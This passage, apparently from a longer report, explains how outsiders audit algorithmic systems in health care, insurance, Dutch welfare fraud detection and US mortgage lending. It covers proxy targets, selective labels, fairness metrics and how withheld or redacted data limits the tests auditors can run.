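Guerdan and colleagues looked at whether the programme changes how well cost stands in for need. They labelled patients high-cost or high-need if they were above the 55th percentile on that measure. Among patients who were not high-need, 37% were high-cost in the whole population, compared with 64% in the programme. Closer supervision could explain the difference, since nurses who watch a patient carefully will order more care. But doctors chose whom to enrol, and the file covers only 452 patient-years of enrolment,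 so the cause is uncertain. An auditor should at least know who was in the programme before comparing costs with illness.

The file doesn't link a patient's records across years, so no one can follow a person over time. It contains the commercial scores but not the formula behind them, so researchers can't change a patient's details and see how the score changes. Guerdan and colleagues write that it also lacks the inputs needed to retrain an algorithm, although the two other teams did train new models on it. Those models can show how the choice of target affects selection, but they don't reproduce the vendor's model.

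New findings are the hardest to trust. For example, Modenesi and colleagues trained a cost model that overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The original study's main results don't compare men and women, so only someone with the real records could rule out a reversal like Rotterdam's.

Public surveys offer real records instead. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar racial gap in a national survey, and reports that care-management models trained on the survey reproduced it. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to one hospital. But the survey contains no scores from a deployed system, so a hospital can use it to learn about the risk of using cost as a target, but not to find out what its own algorithm does.

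### Target choice or unequal error rates

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should look at a medical algorithm's target and at the consequences of decisions. Some researchers and health policy specialists instead judge an algorithm by whether it makes mistakes equally often in each racial group. Coots, Linn and colleagues argue that this standard can harm the people it is supposed to protect.

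Their main example is lung cancer screening. A scan can save a life, but it also costs money and can lead to unnecessary biopsies. Suppose that the benefits outweigh the harms for anyone whose risk is above 2%. If doctors screen everyone above that line, they will miss different shares of the people who have cancer in each group:

| Group | Missed with one 2% threshold | Threshold needed to miss about 15% in every group |
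|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

Miss rates differ between groups because a larger share of the cancers in some groups occurs in people with low estimated risk. Equalizing the miss rates would mean scanning Hispanic patients at 1.1% risk, who can expect more harm than benefit. It would also mean refusing scans to Black patients at 2% to 2.3% risk, who can expect to benefit, and it would not improve the risk estimates.

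The argument works if the estimates are right. But if Hispanic patients had less access to diagnosis, and the data used to build the model therefore missed many of their cancers, their estimated risks would be too low and the 44% would result from a bad target. An auditor can't distinguish these two situations from the error rate alone, but can with a calibration test using cancer diagnoses that don't depend on access to care. Coots and colleagues similarly note that a diabetes model trained only on patients' reports of a diagnosis would underestimate risk in groups with less access to care, so they used a label that also included a blood test.

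The health-cost study supports their emphasis on targets. Changing what the model predicted reduced the bias without setting different cut-offs for Black and White patients. Checking for equal error rates on cost would not have revealed the problem, because cost was the wrong outcome to predict.

However, unlike screening, a care programme with a fixed number of places may have more patients who would benefit than its nurses can see. The hospital then has to decide who goes first, and no risk threshold can determine that order. Discussing kidney transplants, Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity between groups even if other outcomes are worse as a result. They want that choice made openly instead of through a distorted estimate of someone's health.

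Their approach also requires more than a measure of need, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the link between need and benefit as an assumption that health systems make. To test it properly, a hospital could offer some places by lottery among similar patients and compare the outcomes of those who did and did not get one. Few hospitals will have such data, but even a rough estimate of the consequences is useful, because a difference in accuracy can exaggerate the harm. In the diabetes example, adding race to the model corrected large errors in estimated risk, but 94% of people got the same advice either way, and the estimated overall benefit rose by only 0.2%.

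An auditor can ask for data before settling this dispute, because tests of calibration and error rates both need scores, group membership and an outcome that doesn't share the target's faults. The auditor should start with the choice of outcome, since a bad one makes any result calculated from it unreliable.

### A sepsis alert and its disputed outcome

The obvious way to evaluate a hospital alert is to count its missed cases and false alarms. Many studies have now done this for the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis warning tool. In an outside evaluation at the University of Michigan, the tool missed 67% of sepsis cases. The evaluation covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

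Researchers usually summarise the performance of such tools with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65.

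Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined by billing codes. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the evaluation team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A billing code records what the hospital charged for, often after the patient has gone home, so it is a proxy, much as cost was.

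Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The largest outside test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026. It covered 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the health technology reporter Anuja Vaidya asked Epic about the poor results in the meta-analysis, the company cited this study and said that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested first-generation models.

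The new version ranks patients much better, but the same study found that its alerts could still burden staff because a low share of them were correct. To see how both can be true, suppose 50 of a ward's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the alert catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the others, which is typical of a model with an AUROC of about 0.88. Staff would get 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so only 17% would be correct. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence repeated alerts.

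Timing can also make an alert look more useful than it is. The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies reduce those scores to one result per patient, for example by taking the highest. But the highest score might come after a doctor has suspected sepsis. The second version's inputs include medicines given to the patient, so a dose of antibiotics could raise the score. An auditor therefore needs the time of every score, alert and treatment, and the time sepsis began. A file with only one score and one diagnosis per patient wouldn't show whether the alert came before doctors suspected sepsis.

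Deaths are easier to audit because nobody disputes the outcome and hospitals record it for every patient. Modenesi and colleagues examined APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to compare their actual death rates with expected ones. Their data came from a shared dataset that covered 91,713 stays at 147 hospitals and already included the score. Among the stays they used for testing, APACHE predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did. In the lower-risk half, it predicted 5.4%, and 2.4% died. They treat these results as exploratory because they planned this analysis after seeing the test data. Earlier work had also found that the score overestimates deaths.

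Even with these data, the team couldn't compare Hispanic with White patients, because most of the Hispanic patients came from only a few hospitals and any difference might have reflected those hospitals. Adding more patients from the same hospitals would not have fixed this problem.

### Insurers' coverage decisions

American health insurers often require doctors to get their approval before a treatment, which is called prior authorisation. A 2025 survey of 93 health insurers by state insurance regulators found that 84% used AI in some part of their business. Outsiders know far less about what these systems recommend than about the algorithm in the health-cost study, and most of what they know comes from journalists, lawsuits and official inquiries.

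The best-known system is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to override doctors and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims proceed and dismissed several others.

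A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests a possible link, but the figures don't show which denials involved an algorithm. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system that let them reject 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Those claims were for care patients had already received, and Cigna described the software as simple sorting technology.

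The most complete public figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. KFF counted nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, of which insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million, or 6.4%. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

Insurers reversed just under 10% of all denials, and the figures don't show how many of the rest were wrong. The reversal rate of about 82% among appealed denials can't be applied to all denials, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a determined doctor. This is another example of selective labels. Some reversals also happen because a doctor sends in a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

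For a 2022 report, the federal health department's inspector general got a better estimate by taking a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. Medical and coverage experts reviewed the files, and the inspectors concluded that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's rules. The insurers didn't control this measure of error. The sample was drawn from all denials, whether or not a computer was involved, so it can't show whether algorithms make more mistakes than people. The review could have compared the two if each file had recorded the system's recommendation.

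Since 31 March 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers and several other types of plan to publish the percentage of requests they approve, deny and approve after an appeal, along with how long decisions take. The rule requires only totals across all treatments except prescription drugs, so a plan that approves nearly every scan and denies many nursing home stays could report an unremarkable average. Plans don't have to disclose which decisions involved an algorithm, or break the results down by race or illness.

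| Information about a denial | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Whether the patient appealed and won | Totals for each plan |
| Whether the denial followed coverage rules | Occasional government samples |
| What an algorithm recommended | Almost nothing, apart from court files and leaks |
| What happened to the patient afterwards | Surveys of doctors and individual cases |

The last row is the closest to what coverage decisions are supposed to protect. In the American Medical Association's yearly surveys, roughly a quarter to a third of doctors have said that prior authorisation led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The surveys can't provide a rate of harm, because doctors have an interest in the subject and the surveys don't count events. To measure that rate, a researcher would need to compare patients whose requests narrowly failed with similar patients whose requests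 succeeded. This requires linking each request to the patient's later hospital admissions and death, which no public file does.

An independent measure of need is becoming more important because the government has begun to use such systems itself. In January 2026 traditional Medicare started a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments, with clinicians reviewing any denial. The companies receive a share of the money saved by avoiding care they judge to be wasteful. These savings are easy to record, but they rise whether or not the treatment a patient didn't get was necessary.

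## Welfare: can the recorded outcome be trusted?

In the health-cost study, researchers could check the algorithm's scores against laboratory results. Welfare agencies have no similar check for fraud. They learn whether someone broke the rules only if an investigator examines the case, and the finding depends on whom the agency picks, how closely the investigator looks and what the agency counts as a violation.

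The Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam both gave Lighthouse Reports models that had learned from past investigations. Rotterdam withheld the results of the investigations, while Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own records, which included the results. The journalists could therefore test much more in Amsterdam, although the investigation results there came from staff judgements that the city admitted were subjective.

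### Rotterdam's model and the files the city released

Rotterdam built its model with the consulting firm Accenture, and Lighthouse examined the version from 2020 and 2021. That version is a gradient boosting machine, in which each of 500 decision trees is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the trees produce a risk score between 0 and 1.

The 315 inputs include age, gender, neighbourhood, relationship history, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's attitude and appearance. Each year the city treated the 10% of recipients with the highest scores as high-risk. It typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest scorers. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators searched the homes of others.

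Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to get the files. The city first released its source code, a list of inputs ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists, and later released the model itself. It withheld the training records on privacy grounds, then leaked them in the code of a web page of charts. The records did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes.

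Lighthouse moved the rows to a secure location and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. It decided to use the rows under the journalism exemptions in European data protection law and delete them after publication. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked for the data to be deleted. Other researchers can only use the synthetic copy, which reversed one of the comparisons between women and men.

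### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse changed people's recorded gender and scored them again, then did the same with the model's other inputs. Each time, it compared how many people scored above the high-risk cut-off with and without the trait.

The model passes this test, called controlled statistical parity, if

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c),

where d = 1 means a high-risk rating, G is the trait and C stands for all the person's other details. Leaving out C gives ordinary statistical parity, which compares the groups as they are.

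| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone has poor Dutch, or everyone has good Dutch | High-risk rating 2.2 times as likely with poor Dutch |
| Everyone at different ages, from older to younger | Average score rises from 0.45 to 0.56 |
| A mother with money problems, or a man with the opposite traits | High-risk rating almost 3 times as likely for the mother |
| A migrant mother, or a single Dutch man | High-risk rating more than 5 times as likely for the migrant mother |

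The results for parents show why both versions of the test are useful. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the whole file. When the journalists changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other traits that parents tend to have, such as a past relationship.

Some inputs can't be changed on their own. For example, a record can't say that someone has no children and also that they have two. The journalists had to find and follow more than 130 such rules, and a few of their hypothetical people may still be unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The journalists also set the high-risk cut-off using the training file, where scores tend to be higher than among recipients in general.

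Rotterdam could have found some of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether the high-risk group contained too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The city's internal auditors judged the model favourably, according to a government answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer). They reported that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias and that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. But the inputs included gender, which Dutch equality law also protects.

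### What the missing fraud labels ruled out

The leaked rows contained the model's inputs but not the "yes fraud" or "no fraud" label. Lighthouse could therefore show that the model gave young people higher scores, but not whether young people broke the rules more often. If they did, the higher scores might be accurate.

Without the label, the journalists couldn't calculate how often the model flagged women who had done nothing wrong, or run a calibration test like the one in the health-cost study.

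The labels alone would not have been enough, because the city had investigated many of these people because it suspected them. Lighthouse points out that error rates would be most meaningful for people picked at random. Rotterdam had investigated some recipients that way, but the journalists couldn't tell which rows were theirs. Two more columns, one with the result of the investigation and one with the reason for it, would have let them run the missing tests on the random cases.

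### Half the file and a fifth of the city

The training data for Rotterdam's fraud model has the selective labels problem. About half the people in it had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% of the recipients the city had investigated at random.

The main cause is how investigations begin. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report by the team that built an earlier version, explains that nearly all past investigations followed a signal such as a tip from a resident. The city also ran themed investigations, for example of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. These methods find more violations than random selection would, and in different kinds of people.

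A rule for building the training file probably raised the figure further. If the city had investigated someone several times, the team used the first investigation that found a violation. Someone who passed two checks and failed the third appears in the file only as a violation. If each check had a 20% chance of finding a violation, three independent checks would find at least one in 49% of people (1 − 0.8³), so this rule could produce a file like Rotterdam's even if the city had picked everyone at random.

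A high overall rate matters less for a model that ranks people, because if the city had exaggerated everyone's risk equally, the same people would still be at the top of the ranking. The ranking changes when the exaggeration differs between groups. Lighthouse gives the example of women who come to the city's attention mostly through tips, while men come through themed investigations. If tips are better at finding fraud, the model will rate women as riskier even if both sexes break the rules equally often.

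The file was also missing whole groups of people. It included only 52 people under 27, instead of about 880. This shortage is a particular problem because age was the most important input, with nearly three times the weight of the next one. The model's high scores for the youngest recipients were therefore based on very few examples.

Retraining could make these distortions worse, because the city updated the model every year using data that included people the model had selected. *Gemeente Rotterdam* reports that in a 2017 trial of the earlier version, everyone in the high-score group had been investigated before, compared with 31% of a random group. In advice on the Rotterdam case for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues recommend breaking such feedback loops with random samples and selections by human experts.

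### A trial with a random comparison group

The 2017 trial is the best evidence on whether Rotterdam's approach worked. The team drew two groups at random, one from the 1,000 people with the highest scores and the other from all recipients. The same investigators checked both groups without knowing which group each person was in. The last column shows an earlier random sample for comparison.

| Result of the check | High scores (151 people) | Random (101 people) | Earlier random sample (771 people) |
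|---|---|---|---|
| City ended the benefit | 22.5% | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| City reclaimed money | 23.8% | 24.8% | 13.0% |
| Either or both | 40.4% | 30.7% | 24.3% |

The team concluded that the model worked. It clearly found more benefits to end, but it was no better than chance at finding money to reclaim. The difference in the bottom row could also be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time if the model had no effect.

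Investigators reclaimed money from 25% of one random group and 13% of the other, a difference too large to put down to chance. Gemeente Rotterdam suggests that investigators may have changed how they made their choices, or that more recipients now shared their housing costs. If the first explanation is right, even the results from a random sample reflect the investigators' habits as well as the recipients' behaviour.

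The label was also broad. The team wanted to predict whether someone received more than they were entitled to, and left out intent because the files often lacked proof of it. In practice, the team counted a violation whenever the city had reclaimed money or had ended or adjusted the benefit. The rule did not depend on the direction of the adjustment, so a correction in the recipient's favour would apparently have counted too.

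An early version of the training file had a different fault: it recorded people's details as they stood after the investigation. A model trained on it predicted that people living outside Rotterdam were especially likely to break the rules. Only residents of the city could get the benefit, so investigators had probably discovered that these people lived elsewhere and updated their addresses. The team fixed this by reconstructing the information available to the city just before each investigation, which an outside researcher could do only with dated records.

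### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and find more real problems among them. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications, whereas Rotterdam's scored people already receiving welfare. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center story produced with MIT Technology Review.

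The model used only 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it easier to see how each input affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where one employee checked whether it needed investigating and another investigated it. A third made the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

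The model's target was whether staff had judged an application "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect people without Dutch nationality, the model would have learned that bias.

After running the journalists' tests, city officials gave Lighthouse Reports a confusion matrix for each group, which counts four kinds of result:

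- true positives (TP), which the model flagged and staff considered worth investigating
- false positives (FP), which the model flagged but staff did not consider worth investigating
- false negatives (FN), which the model missed
- true negatives (TN), which the model rightly left alone

The published percentages for the original model are enough to work out all four numbers. Here they are for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

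| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 209 | 354 |
| False positives | 137 | 177 |
| False negatives | 261 | 243 |
| True negatives | 393 | 226 |

In this data, staff considered 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, while Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The table therefore seems to cover selected cases, so error rates calculated from it may not hold for ordinary applicants.

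### Four ways to compare the groups

These measures use the same four counts but answer different questions:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: how many applicants does the model flag? | (TP + FP) / all | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate: how many applicants who don't need investigating does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 26% | 44% |
| False discovery rate: how many of its flags are wrong? | FP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 33% |
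| False positive share: how many of all applicants does it wrongly flag? | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |

For Dutch applicants, for example, the false positive rate is 137 / (137 + 393), or 26%.

Three of the measures suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The same conflict divided ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. It arises here because staff more often labelled applicants from one group as worth investigating.

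A more accurate model could narrow the gaps between groups in both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, since a perfect model would have no false positives in either group. Lighthouse therefore goes too far when it writes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. But this did happen in Amsterdam, where the city was changing the balance of errors between groups.

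The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. A weakness of the city's measure is that it depends on how many people in a group need no investigation. Suppose staff consider 90 of 100 people in one group worth investigating and 50 of 100 in another. If the model wrongly flags ten people in each, both groups have a false positive share of 10%. But the model has flagged everyone in the first group who needed no investigation, and only a fifth of those in the second.

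Every measure except statistical parity also depends on the staff's judgement being right. Suppose that staff had no good reason to suspect 50 of the 354 non-Dutch true positives, or about one in seven. Moving them to the false positives would raise the false positive rate from 44% to 50%. It would also raise the false discovery rate from 33% to 43%, which would reverse the original result by making flags on non-Dutch applicants wrong more often than flags on Dutch ones. The confusion matrix can't show whether staff made such mistakes.

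### Reweighting the data

Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

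The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few deployers do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. The city could count each case like this:

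| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

Both groups now appear to need investigation equally often, so the model is less likely to use inputs correlated with nationality. The method removes the original difference whether it came from biased staff or from real differences between applications.

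It worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share afterwards, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. So did the gap for full-time parents, whom the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag. The city had not looked at parents in its own bias analysis.

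### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. According to Lighthouse, it also sent more people to investigators than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants. If the training data had exaggerated everyone's risk equally, it would be possible to correct a score by multiplying its odds:

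real odds = score odds × (odds in the population / odds in the training data).

A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. With half the training cases labelled worth investigating and a real rate of 7%, the corrected odds are about 0.096, or a probability of 9%. The 0.56 cut-off would therefore have caught many applications that seemed more likely than not to need investigation but had only about a 9% chance of needing it. Lighthouse notes that the city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. Rotterdam's model was less exposed to the problem because the city investigated the highest-ranked people, whatever their scores.

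The reversal in bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

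The city's account is more positive about accuracy. A project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's finding is easier to check because it published its data and code, while the overview gives no figures. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so neither had an ideal comparison.

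Project manager Paul de Koning told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about another year to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, decided to stop instead. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot with enormous bias.

Lighthouse gives two dates for that decision. According to its methodology, the city shelved the pilot in late November 2023, but its summary of the investigation, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, puts the end of the project in the fall of 2024. The earlier date is right. The alderman announced the decision to the council in November 2023, and councillors agreed to it the following April. In July 2024, openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) already described the project as over. The Algorithm Register lists the end date as September 2023, which is probably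 when the city stopped using the model.

### What each kind of access allowed

| Test | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Change one trait and score the person again | Yes | Yes, for the model's 15 inputs |
| Compare how often the model flags each group | Only in the training data | Yes, including in the live pilot |
| Compare error rates between groups | No | Yes, against staff judgements |
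| See what happened after the city changed the model | No | Yes |
| Study combinations such as migrant women | Scores only | No |

Amsterdam's approach allowed more tests and didn't require a leak or the release of anyone's records. But the city returned a separate matrix for each characteristic, so outsiders couldn't check how the model treated migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against such a subgroup in place. The reporters could have asked for matrices that combined characteristics, although the counts for small groups would have been very low.

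They also had to trust the city's figures. Lighthouse saw no sign that officials had altered the figures, which largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. But the city could not recreate the original split between the cases it had used to train the model and those it had kept for testing. A model can look more accurate than it is if some of its training cases end up in the test set. The new results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were similar. Saving the original split and a copy of the data would have avoided both problems.

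### Unequal treatment and proxy failure

Most of the findings from both cities concern unequal treatment. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) defines direct discrimination as treating someone differently from others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, without an objective justification. Rotterdam's rescoring test is strong evidence of different treatment, since changing only a person's recorded gender changed their score. The test can't show whether the city had an objective justification. Language raises a similar issue, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by language indirectly discriminates by origin.

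Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It told Lighthouse that its own tests had reached similar conclusions, that it had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and that it now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It also defended the purpose of the checks, which was to spot changes in people's circumstances before they had been overpaid or underpaid for long.

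People still disagree about which inputs are fair, and more data wouldn't settle that disagreement. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues accept age as a criterion but reject gender, postcode, literacy and number of children. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, considered using age discriminatory, and the city removed it.

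None of these findings shows a proxy failure, because a model can treat groups differently and still find the people who are being overpaid. Showing one requires evidence that the label led the model away from the city's goal. The clearest sign of this comes from Rotterdam's 2017 trial, where 8% of the high-score group had already left welfare for work or study before the checks began, compared with 3% of the random group. The project team suspected that the model was unintentionally picking out people who were about to move into work or study.

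The label may be the reason, because it counted any investigation that ended someone's benefit as a violation, and people close to finding work may be more likely to have their benefit ended during a check. This would also fit the trial's results, in which the model was better than chance at finding benefits to end but not at finding money to reclaim. The team didn't test this explanation, but it proposed a second score for each person's chance of leaving welfare for a good reason, so that the city could offer help instead of an investigation.

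In Amsterdam, the label records whether caseworkers suspected wrongdoing, but more than half of investigations into applications find none, according to city figures. A model that copied the caseworkers' suspicions perfectly would therefore mostly flag people whose investigations would find no wrongdoing, even if it treated every group the same. A better label would record what the investigation found, and auditing a random sample would show how much wrongdoing the caseworkers had missed.

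After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, even though it had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on bias in caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

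## Credit: does removing fields for privacy change the answer?

American regulators hold a detailed record of most mortgage applications and publish a version with some fields removed. Researchers have looked for racial gaps in both versions. Including the removed fields makes the gap much smaller but does not eliminate it.

### What lenders report

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report their lending to the government, partly to help people spot possible discrimination. The data have one row per application and include applications that lenders turned down, which the public credit benchmarks leave out.

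For years, the records lacked most of what lenders look at when they decide. Since 2018, many lenders have also had to report:

- the applicant's credit score
- the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income
- the combined loan-to-value ratio, which is all the borrowing against the home divided by its value
- the result from any automated underwriting system, a program that checks whether a loan is safe enough for a government-backed scheme to buy or insure

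The most widely used underwriting system is Desktop Underwriter. It belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders. Lenders can overrule the system's recommendation.

The records for 2025 came from 4,782 institutions, according to FFIEC (2026), the council of federal regulators that publishes them. American Banker's *Rocket leads UWM in 2025 HMDA loan count, trails in volume* (2026) gives a total of more than 13.5 million records, up from 12.1 million for 2024. Anyone can download the records, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) first modifies them to protect privacy, as it explains in *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*.

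### What the public file leaves out

The CFPB set out its changes in *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019). The main ones are:

| Field | Regulators' file | Public file |
|---|---|---|
| Lender, census tract, race, sex and income | Yes | Yes |
| Decision and reasons for denial | Yes | Yes, without free text |
| Loan amount and property value | Exact | Midpoint of a $10,000 band |
| Age | In years | Mostly ten-year bands |
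| Debt-to-income ratio | Exact | Exact from 36% to just under 50%, otherwise in bands |
| Combined loan-to-value ratio | Exact | Exact |
| Credit score | Yes | No |
| Underwriting system's result | Yes | No |
| Address, application date and decision date | Yes | No |

The CFPB worried most that someone could match the file to public property records, which often name the borrower and give the exact loan amount. It found that the lender, census tract and loan amount contributed most to making a record unique. It therefore made the published amount less precise. For example, a loan of $117,834 appears as $115,000.

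The CFPB removed credit scores and underwriting results because someone who had identified a borrower in another way would then learn them. Credit scores do little to help anyone identify a borrower, since they aren't public. The owners of two underwriting systems also feared that outsiders could use the underwriting results to work out how the systems were designed, which is a concern about trade secrets rather than borrowers' privacy.

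Consumer groups suggested publishing each credit score as a percentile range or a z-score, which shows how far the score is from that year's average. The CFPB replied that this would be about as sensitive as the score itself. Its reply is convincing for z-scores, because anyone who knew the average and spread of that year's scores could recover the original score. It is less convincing for wide percentile ranges, since the CFPB publishes high and low debt-to-income ratios in bands.

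The CFPB also accepts that denied applicants are much harder to identify, since no property record exists for a loan that was never made. But publishing scores only for denied applicants wouldn't help much, because researchers need to compare these applicants with approved applicants who had similar scores.

Researchers and advocates told the newsroom The Markup that some lenders delay applications until people give up, which keeps those lenders' denial rates low. The public file shows that an applicant withdrew but, because the dates are removed, not how long they had waited.

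### The Markup's analysis of the public file

Earlier newspaper investigations had found that lenders denied Black applicants more often than White applicants with similar incomes. The industry replied that the data lacked credit scores and the two ratios. When the ratios became public, The Markup tested whether they explained the gap.

*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes the method. The Markup began with more than 17 million records for 2019 and kept 2,433,071 applications for conventional mortgages, which the government doesn't insure. All were from people buying a home to live in, and all ended in either a loan or a denial. The Markup then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a denial while holding the others constant. Its model had 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, both ratios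 and the type of lender.

Black applicants were 80% more likely to be denied than White applicants who were similar on the other variables. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants. In Chicago, Black applicants were 150% more likely to be denied than similar White applicants.

The public file also names every lender. The Markup identified seven that were at least twice as likely to deny Black or Latino applicants as similar White ones. One of the seven, Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation, said its own analysis included credit information and found no significant racial gaps. Another, Movement Mortgage, disputed the result but gave no details. Outsiders cannot check either reply because the public file lacks credit scores.

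### The same question with the confidential file

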